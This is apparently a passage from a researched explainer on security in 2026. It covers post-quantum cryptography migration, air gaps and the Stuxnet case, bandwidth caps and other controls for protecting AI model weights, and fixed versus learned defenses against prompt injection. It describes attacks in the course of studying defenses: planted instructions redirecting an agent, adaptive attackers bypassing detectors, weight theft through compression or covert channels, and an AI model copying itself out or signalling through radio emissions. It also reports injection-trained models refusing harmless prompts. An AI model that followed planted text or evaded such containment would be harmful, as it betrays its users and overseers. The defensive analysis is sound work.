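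Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the same names would probably appear even without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. Valsorda's reading is plausible and would explain the hurry, but the list alone is weak evidence for it. Hurst adds that operators don't need to settle the question, because the advice is the same either way.

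On November 30 Anthropic had also published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which caused some confusion that week. The NCSC said the attack did not threaten the standards and that organizations should keep migrating on existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Valsorda finds the result mildly reassuring because it suggests that the companies have been attacking the new standards and this was the best they found. That is reasonable, although companies that withhold some findings might withhold others.

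### How standards are replaced

Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography are hard. As Hurst explains, cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular problem efficiently, but how hard that problem is remains open. Proofs about whole systems also depend on assumptions. The evidence that these problems are hard is mostly that many capable people have failed to solve them, and AI models can now add to that evidence or overturn it.

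NIST therefore chooses standards through long public contests. It invited post-quantum proposals in 2016, let researchers attack them for years, and published the first resulting standards in August 2024. These include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Such contests are meant to find weaknesses before adoption, as happened with HAWK, a candidate in a later round. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already moving to new algorithms.

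Green allows for an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems or if we live in "Minicrypt". This is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where symmetric encryption works but public-key encryption is impossible. Strangers could no longer agree on a secret over an open network and would have to exchange keys some other way beforehand. The 2026 results do not show that this is the case.

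Replacing an old encryption standard takes years, even after a new one exists. Operators first have to find every place where they use the old standard, including old devices and software from suppliers. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm before either can use it. Hurst notes that intelligence agencies and military commands may keep equipment running for decades, and some of it may be difficult to update.

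Key agreement is the most urgent part to replace, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and a new algorithm protects only new messages. Signatures are less exposed to this problem but harder to replace. A browser trusts a website because of a chain of signed certificates, and a forger can exploit any old certificate authority the browser still accepts. Valsorda therefore warns that new signatures protect users only after the last vulnerable authority is removed.

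Progress toward post-quantum encryption is uneven. Whitehouse says that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates will get the rest without doing anything. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's requirements for US national security systems have a January 1 deadline. NIST plans to deprecate RSA-2048 in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

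Many systems use a hybrid during the transition, combining an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. The two layers depend on different mathematics, so their failures should be less correlated than those of two similar filters. If Valsorda is right about the curves, most of the protection would come from ML-KEM, but the hybrid would still be far more secure than the curve alone. Valsorda notes that the NSA previously advised against hybrids and now accepts this one, apparently because it is the most widely available.

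### Planning for replacement

Cryptographic agility, or crypto-agility, is an organization's ability to change its cryptographic algorithms quickly and safely. Microsoft's *Plan cryptographic agility and post-quantum readiness* (2026) says this requires finding, prioritizing and updating everything that depends on those algorithms. In practice, the organization keeps an inventory, writes software so that engineers can replace an algorithm without rewriting the rest, and rehearses the change.

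The NCSC made agility part of its migration advice in December. Its *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that "cryptography is developing more quickly than we are used to". Ivezic's *Crypto-Agility Program* (2026) recommends treating the post-quantum migration as a first test, because the choice of post-quantum algorithms is already changing. An organization that spends five years replacing one fixed algorithm with another gains little flexibility if it then has to start again from nothing.

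Even with cryptographic agility, a cipher stays fixed until people change it, as a firewall's list does. AI can help by looking for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, which is the reason Anthropic and OpenAI give for testing their models' cryptographic abilities. Both companies are also adding safeguards meant to stop those models from helping users develop new attacks, so learned defenses now provide some protection for fixed ones. Withholding the attack methods may also delay attacks, but other researchers can find the same mathematics, so the algorithms still need to be replaced.

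Attackers can also target the ability to change algorithms. A system that supports many algorithms has more code to check, which goes against the principle of economy of mechanism, and it may let an attacker steer a connection toward the weakest algorithm the system still accepts. Devices normally use a signature to check that a software update is genuine, so if the signature algorithm fails before it is replaced, an attacker could forge the update meant to replace it. For devices that will stay in service for decades, the update mechanism should therefore be among the first things to get post-quantum signatures.

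## Air gaps and data-rate limits around AI models

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Unlike encryption, which protects data on networks that attackers can reach, an air gap doesn't depend on a mathematical problem staying hard. But the owners of an isolated system still have to install software, repair equipment and collect results, and they usually do so by making exceptions for USB sticks, engineers' laptops and the people who carry them.

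### Stuxnet at Natanz

The best-known test of an air gap took place at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in central Iran. Its centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, stood more than fifty feet underground, and the computers controlling them had no internet connection. A program called Stuxnet still reached those computers and damaged centrifuges by changing how they ran. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) relays a report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that the United States and Israel led the operation.

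Ralph Langner, a security researcher who specializes in industrial control systems, spent three years analyzing the code. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions. The first existed by 2007, and someone had to install it directly on a computer or bring in an infected file on a USB stick. The second appeared in 2009 and could copy itself across trusted networks and USB sticks.

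According to Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, every known Stuxnet infection began outside the plant, contrary to early accounts that the worm had escaped from it. Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and researchers traced it back to five Iranian organizations with close links to the nuclear program. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's explanation that contractors had legitimate access to the plant but weaker security than the plant did, and sooner or later carried infected devices inside.

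How the first version got in is less certain. De Volkskrant reported in 2024 that a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, had released it, and SecurityWeek describes a claim that it arrived in a water pump. Langner rejected that part of the story, and Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm it because the information is still classified. Earlier reports had named an Iranian engineer. In all these accounts, somebody with permission to enter brought the code in.

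The air gap did make the attack much harder. The attackers could not reach the control computers from abroad, so they needed both people with access and a program that could work without further instructions. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant, which Langner thinks they could not have obtained just by studying its network traffic and computer settings. Iran later changed the layout of its centrifuges in ways that would have made the first version useless. SystemTek (2024) reports that Hayden put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion. Nobody knows how much of that was due to the air gap, but few attackers could afford a small fraction of it.

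Isolation probably also affected how long the attack went unnoticed. *Stuxnet, Digital Weapons, and Countdown to Zero Day* (Ryssdal, 2014) reprints the opening of a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, which describes what International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors saw at Natanz in January 2010. The plant had about 8,700 centrifuges, and replacing 800 in a year would have been normal. According to diplomats, workers had removed 900 to 1,000 in a short period, and a former senior agency official guessed that 2,000 were damaged. The inspectors had no right to ask why, and nearly a year passed before they learned the cause.

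Design errors let Stuxnet spread from one of the five organizations to many other computers in Iran and abroad, and a little-known Belarusian antivirus company came across it in 2010. Although no antivirus company had understood a sample of the first version when someone submitted it to a shared virus-scanning service in 2007, a connected plant might have caught Stuxnet sooner because outside specialists could have watched for odd behavior. Langner thinks a thorough look at the traffic between the plant's own machines could have exposed the second version within hours. An air-gapped system still needs monitoring, and the people inside have to do it.

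Stuxnet only had to get into the systems at the Natanz enrichment plant, because it could sabotage them without sending any data back out. Someone who wants to steal an AI model has to get a very large file out, so limiting the rate of outbound data can hinder the theft, though it would not have protected Natanz.

### Security levels for model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can remove the safety training its developer added. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, defines five security levels for protecting weights, based on 38 ways an attacker might gain access to them. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 to stop organized criminals and insiders, and level 5, or SL5, to stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

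Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, informally estimated that most leading AI developers were then finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3. Developers don't publish the information outsiders would need to check this estimate. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that aims to give developers the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

In March 2026, the task force published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. If Hayden's figure is right, Stuxnet was an operation of at least this size. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures specific to that case.

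The standard has two layers of isolation. The outer layer is a network for developing, training and using models inside the company. It is air-gapped only in the sense that it has no connection to any outside network, since it may link several buildings or cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.

This network contains weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Its computers run only software that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. AI models can propose and write experiments, but the experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges. A hardware device limits how fast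 data can leave the enclave.

### The arithmetic of a bandwidth cap

Suppose a model's weights take up 5 terabytes and the only link out of the enclave carries at most 10 megabits per second. Five terabytes is 4 × 10^13 bits, so the transfer takes

4 × 10^13 ÷ 10^7 = 4 million seconds,

or about 46 days, even if the thief uses the whole link without interruption.

The device that enforces the cap only has to count bits. It works the same way whether the data is a research summary, an encrypted file or a piece of the weights disguised as ordinary text, so a thief can't get around the cap with a better disguise. The device could also be simple enough to meet Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor, provided that engineers protect it from tampering and route all outgoing data through it.

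A rate cap delays theft but doesn't rule it out. The link in this example could carry the weights out almost eight times in a year. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) instead describes a limit on the total, under which nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything if only 10 gigabytes have left the data center. In the example, that would be 0.2% of the weights. But an enclave in daily operation will eventually use up any fixed allowance, and once its operators renew the allowance every month, the limit is a rate cap again.

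The delay is useful if someone notices the theft in time or if the model is out of date before the copy is complete. Anthropic's existing limits depend on noticing the theft. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes controls on outbound traffic that take advantage of the weights' large size. A thief has to send so much data that the traffic looks unusual, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Thiergart and colleagues want a cap low enough to protect the weights even if nobody detects the attempt, and would add monitoring to it. Anthropic's version is easier to introduce, but it relies on an adaptive defense detecting the traffic.

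If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, 46 days would become less than 12. A thief may also accept a copy that performs slightly worse than the original. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats such compression as a practical threat and recommends limiting uploads to the minimum that legitimate users need.

The defender can restore the margin by lowering the cap, but this is a far greater burden than lengthening an encryption key. Halving the cap only doubles the time a thief needs, and it also halves the amount of legitimate work that can leave the enclave. A millionfold improvement in compressing weights would defeat any usable cap, but it is impossible for a model of any complexity, because a copy that small would lose almost everything the model had learned.

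### How legitimate traffic sets a minimum

A cap can't be lower than the traffic the enclave needs to send. Language models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of about four characters, or 32 bits without compression. A model that writes 50 tokens a second for one user therefore needs 1,600 bits per second. The table multiplies this rough figure by different numbers of simultaneous users and gives the time a thief would need to take 5 terabytes using the whole link.

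| Simultaneous users | Lowest workable cap | Time to copy 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 megabits per second | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 160 megabits per second | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 gigabits per second | 7 hours |

So a cap protects a model well if a company uses it for its own research, but very little if it serves the public from a single site. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have the first case in mind, in which a developer is close to automating AI research and its best model is worth more inside the company than as a product. Their standard allows no publicly accessible systems on the network. They state their assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that developers need other controls if it does not hold.

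Developers can lower the minimum by sending less data. The standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Compression also helps the defender, because text generally shrinks more than weights do. If answers could be compressed to a tenth of their size, each cap in the table could be ten times lower and each theft would take ten times as long.

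*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes this further. It proposes a design in which the most capable model only gives very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the reply that users read. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest that, for research, the strong model could send out a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out. Both arrangements lose some quality because the weaker model may misinterpret what it receives, but they could allow a cap far below any in the table.

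### Small secrets and other exits

A bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key passes through the 10-megabit-per-second link in about 26 microseconds, and a hundred lines of code, at 50 characters each, take 4 milliseconds. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. Even at a megabyte each, 500 documents would take less than seven minutes.

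Some of the most valuable secrets in AI are short. A new training method may come down to a few lines of code, and a competitor who learns it may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends RAND's five security levels to this kind of knowledge. Researchers also carry it in their heads, so protecting it depends much more on vetting people and limiting who knows what. A model's ordinary answers can leak value too. An attacker who collects enough of them can train a cheaper model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. The data-rate cap lets these answers through by design.

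Even for weights, the cap protects only the link it is on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that weights could leave through a data center's main network, its management network or covert channels. Servers commonly contain a small separate processor, with its own network connection, that lets administrators restart or repair them remotely. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applies here, because a strict limit on the main link is pointless if the maintenance link is unlimited.

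Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals, which a skilled attacker may be able to read from a distance. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate. Their draft standard therefore requires shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, a 10-billion-fold reduction in power. The draft leaves open whether developers need that much shielding.

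Developers sometimes have to move weights between enclaves, and the standard requires them to use encrypted drives for anything too big for the cap. These drives are the largest route out of an enclave. A courier who takes 5 terabytes across a city in five hours moves data at an average of 2.2 gigabits per second, over 200 times the rate of the capped link. Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief does not have the key, and the cap cannot stop someone from sending out a key because keys are so small. The standard therefore requires keys to be kept in dedicated hardware and two people to approve operations that involve the keys or the weights.

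### One-way links

A data diode carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one end has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so no software error or stolen password can make data flow backward. An incoming diode lets operators load new data into an isolated system without creating a path for the weights to leak out. An outgoing diode can send logs to outside specialists without giving anyone a way in. Such logs might have made the attack at Natanz easier to detect, if the specialists had known what to look for.

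RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility designed around such links for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes. It also leaves out every unnecessary feature, an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism. It uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a component behaves, for the most critical components and for the rules by which the parts exchange data.

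Diodes cannot isolate a service that answers questions, because data must flow both in and out. Using a separate diode for each direction makes each link easier to check, since it carries data only one way. But questions can still contain harmful instructions, and answers can still leak secrets. The outgoing diode also needs a data-rate cap, because a fast link could carry out the model's weights.

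Incoming data is harder to secure than outgoing data, as it was at Natanz. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated detectors have screened it for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions, with people reviewing what the detectors flag. These detectors have to interpret the data's content, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best ones available are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The standard can therefore protect against theft of the weights largely by limiting how much data leaves, but its protection against sabotage still depends on these adaptive defenses.

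Air gaps can also protect the outside world from the model. OpenAI moved to offline training in 2026 for this reason, and others have called for testing the most capable models on air-gapped computers for the same reason. Thiergart doubts that any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

### Costs

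The most obvious drawback is slower research. AI researchers normally try an idea, look at the result and change the code within minutes. In a weight enclave, they would have to submit each change for testing and signing first. Research that examines the weights directly, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), would slow down the most because it can't move outside the enclave. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict compartments typical of US government programs would have a "prohibitive" effect on productivity in the AI industry.

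The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, which may make training across several sites impractical. Developers increasingly want to train this way because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, cite Microsoft, which connects its data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together in near real time. As a speculative alternative, the SL5 draft mentions sites that train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues list multi-site training among their main open questions and invite evidence that might change the rule on network connections.

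Isolation also makes software harder to patch. Staff have to make an exception to the isolation for each update, test it and sign it, and the flaw remains until the update is installed. An outside attacker can't easily reach a flaw on an isolated machine, so the delay is less dangerous than on a public server. The delay matters more when the attacker is already inside, including when the attacker is an AI model running there. Guo and Tomlinson note that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, and that AI is making attacks quicker to develop. RAND's design avoids much of the patching by keeping the software unchanged, which suits a facility with one narrow task but would seriously handicap research.

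Finally, the organization comes to depend on a small group of people. The SL5 draft allows only staff with the highest of five internal clearances to enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. They may not bring in wireless devices, and some face restrictions on their work after they leave the organization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the upper levels of protection for algorithmic insights to include limits on remote work, travel and communication. Many people would turn down a job on those terms, and Thiergart says that leading engineers don't want to move to a data center in the desert.

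Those who accept become obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service. Private companies can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether their vetting could be good enough for SL5. The two-person rule helps because an attacker has to recruit or deceive two people, but two people who share a grievance or a manager are more likely to both be willing. The Natanz attack suggests that couriers and contractors warrant at least as much attention as employees.

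### What exists in 2026

Some of these controls are already in use. In May 2025 Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth and two-party authorization among its security measures for model weights. The measures were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers, a much weaker threat than SL5 assumes, and the company said its bandwidth limits were not yet as low as it wanted. Introducing the limits also helped the company, because it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Data diodes, shielded rooms and encrypted drives are also established products, and governments have long experience with isolated facilities.

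The complete designs exist only on paper. The SL5 draft is version 0.1, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at AI developers does not reach SL5. Some of the hardware isn't ready. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep weights secret even from the host computer, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection still relies partly on the host's processor. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them long before they decide to adopt SL5. RAND says its inference data centers could be built today with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. It proposes these data centers mainly for national security and emergency response.

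NIST's document analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, and its comment period ended on September 25. Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. They mention that some high-security sites can limit the data rate at their gateways and operators sometimes need physical air gaps, but they put more emphasis on monitoring, repeated identity checks and human approval of critical actions. They also count AI agents among the insiders who might misuse their access. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and power systems to other work. A July workshop agenda from NIST (2026) includes a proposal from the SL5 team for secure work areas in AI data centers, so the rules for those areas are also at an early stage.

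Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centers still lack established security standards. Even the SL5 draft gives no figure for how many bits per second should be allowed to leave an enclave. Each developer would have to work out its own limit from how large its model is, how long an attacker might wait and how much research it is willing to delay.

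## Fixed rules and learned detectors against prompt injection

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Many agents read email, web pages and shared files that strangers can write to. Prompt injection is text planted in such material to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Some developers train models to recognize or ignore planted instructions, which is a learned defense. Others assume the model will sometimes follow planted instructions and put fixed rules around it to limit the damage.

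### Why agents mistake data for instructions

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the user's request and the text of a stranger's email, and nothing in the model reliably keeps the two apart. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models.

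Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no such separation between instructions and data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that others can trick into misusing its authority.

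An example from the research on CaMeL, one of the fixed defenses below, shows the problem. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The assistant has to read the notes to find both before it can send the document. An attacker who can edit the notes might plant text that makes the assistant send other files as well, or send the right file to the wrong person.

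### Detectors and trained resistance

A detector is a classifier that checks the notes before the assistant reads them and blocks them if they seem to contain planted instructions. Developers can also train the assistant's model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or mark the notes as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in them. If these methods worked correctly on every text, the assistant could do its normal work without further restrictions.

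The attacks in the training data tend to look alike, so a model can score well by learning their usual appearance without learning to recognize harmful intent. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using prompts that contained no attack. They used two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign.

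In one experiment, each prompt contained two harmless exam questions. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Adding one word common in attacks, such as "sudo" (a command that grants administrator rights), raised false refusals by up to 50%, but adding an unrelated technical term did not. Accuracy on topics missing from the training data fell by up to 40%.

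An assistant with these habits might refuse Bob's harmless notes because they come after the user's request or mention a system administrator's command. It might also miss an attack that lacks the usual signs, although Li and colleagues did not test this. Newer models trained on more varied attacks may do better.

Tests against a fixed list of known attacks can make learned defenses look much stronger than they are. Dongol (2026) reports in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that adaptive attackers, who change their methods to suit the defense, bypassed twelve recent defenses, most of which had previously reported attack success rates near zero. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that AI attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases on the first turn but in 8.3 to 19.0% when allowed 15 rounds.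 Willison argues that a detector catching 99% of attacks still fails by the standards of computer security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this design. In the example it works as follows:

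1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the plan line by line.
3. To extract the name and address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns them as values in a required format, such as an email address. The privileged model never sees these values.
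4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The plan is complete before any model reads the notes, so planted text can't add a step such as forwarding the user's inbox, but it can change a value the plan uses. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address as Bob's, a correct plan still sends the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the two-model design, and Willison writes that he had not known of it.

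The labels and the policy address that flaw. Since the address came from the notes, its label marks it as untrusted. A policy can allow the email only if the address is already among the user's trusted contacts, and otherwise have the interpreter ask the user. This check depends on where the address came from, so planting more persuasive text does not help an attacker pass it. The interpreter plays much the same role as Anderson's reference monitor.

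### FIDES and labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels but does not require a complete plan in advance. Its planning model chooses one action at a time and can see trusted results as they arrive. If a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it, without reading the contents.

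Each label has two parts. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists who may read the data, and only readers allowed to see every input may see the combined result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the document, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its inputs depend on trusted data alone. The permitted-flow policy allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Developers can allow an outgoing message that satisfies either policy.

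In the example, Bob's address comes from untrusted notes, so the email fails the trusted-action policy. It passes the permitted-flow policy if Bob is allowed to read the document. An attacker would not be on the list of permitted readers, so FIDES would block an email to the attacker's address. The attacker might still get the assistant to send Bob the wrong document, as long as Bob is allowed to read that one too.

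The planner can also read a variable directly, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks any action it proposes for the rest of the task.

### Lost tasks and extra tokens

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o, counted successful injections, and corrected the benchmark's scoring errors by hand. An undefended agent allowed 152 injections. The best learned defense reported for the benchmark, in which a model removes tools the task doesn't need, allowed 20. With its policy checks turned off, FIDES allowed 21, so hiding untrusted text was about as effective as the learned defense. With the checks on, FIDES allowed none.

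All the attacks followed one template. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a detector, but it matters less here because the policy blocks forbidden actions regardless of how an attacker words the injection.

The drawback is that the agent no longer completes some tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

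| Environment | No defense | Labels and checks, no hidden variables | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose actions depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

On average across the four environments, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes rather than the rules, as it often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and FIDES probably reduces task completion less with current ones.

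In less encouraging measurements from November 2026, *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30.0% of tasks when not under attack and used 4.86 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A defense that processes incoming text, combined with one that restricts tools, completed 77.5% of tasks with 0.60 times the tokens, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded.

*CapLite* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task attempt, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded against CaMeL. The study's own fixed defense let none through and completed about as many tasks with 17,100 tokens per attempt, so CaMeL's high token use comes from its particular design rather than from fixed rules in general. Three less strict defenses had task completion rates 6 to 12 percentage points higher under attack, but let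 through between 214 and 676 attacks.

CaMeL's guarantee may have held even though a few attacks against it were recorded as successful. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real breach. Some scores of this kind count an action as successful even though the policy blocked it.

### Counting approvals

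In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons overstate how much fixed rules reduce an agent's usefulness. Real agents often need a person to approve consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files by itself but needs approval for most other tool calls. The usual benchmarks don't count these approvals, so they compare a restricted agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that effectively gets unlimited help.

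They propose measuring autonomy instead. One measure is the total number of approvals needed on the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of all tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) ÷ (all tasks).

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. One was Prudentia, their extension of FIDES with a planner that knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes entirely on its own.

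| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and checks, no hidden variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure the fixed rules help, because they show which actions are safe enough to take without asking for approval. With unlimited approvals, the first three agents had similar overall completion rates.

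This matters for security as well as convenience, since people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag. But the experiments assume that the person always decides correctly. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. An eleventh task planted by an attacker would then also count as trusted, so the user has to read the email carefully.

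On a second benchmark, which simulated GitLab and Reddit, attackers diverted the undefended agent from its task in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. With Prudentia, no attacks succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. The tasks were easy for this kind of defense because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

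### Security relative to an obedient agent

Benchmarks can't show that no attack will ever succeed, and proving it requires first defining a successful attack. Noninterference, a classical definition of security, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. A useful assistant often fails this test. For example, if a user wants the assistant to answer any meeting request with the times they are free, its replies must reveal part of the user's calendar.

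Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same rules but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if the following holds for every two possible values of the user's secret data:

if an attacker can tell the two values apart using the real agent, an attacker can also tell them apart using the reference agent.

The attacker may send different text to each agent. Suppose planted text makes the calendar assistant reveal the user's free times. A genuine meeting request would have revealed the same times, so the injection adds no leak. If the planted text also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email would get the reference agent to reveal the code.

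The definition leaves out some harm that users would care about. In the example with Bob, suppose the plan sends the document to whatever address the notes contain, with no policy check. If an attacker writes their own address in the notes, even the reference agent sends them the document, so the real agent can leak it and still count as relatively secure. The definition covers only the additional harm that occurs when the model follows planted text, so the system still needs a separate check on the recipient.

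Dongol proved a general result about a rule called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that planted text could cause the agent to misuse. Any plan is then relatively secure, however the model interprets the text, provided that each injection causes a single tool call and that neither the secrets nor the fence's responses affect when the model follows an injection. The proof assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

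A fence would also stop the assistant from helping Bob, because the assistant has to read the notes before it can send anything. The user could approve the email instead, but permission to send any one email is not secure, because planted text can make the assistant use it on a different email. Approval of one exact email is secure if the attacker can't see timing and the model eventually stops obeying planted text. CaMeL-style labels that block private data from leaving were secure in Dongol's example but also blocked the honest reply.

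Labels can miss a leak when the plan branches. If the assistant sends "yes" or "no" depending on private data, the choice reveals something about that data, even though each word is harmless on its own. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol leaves this protection for future work.

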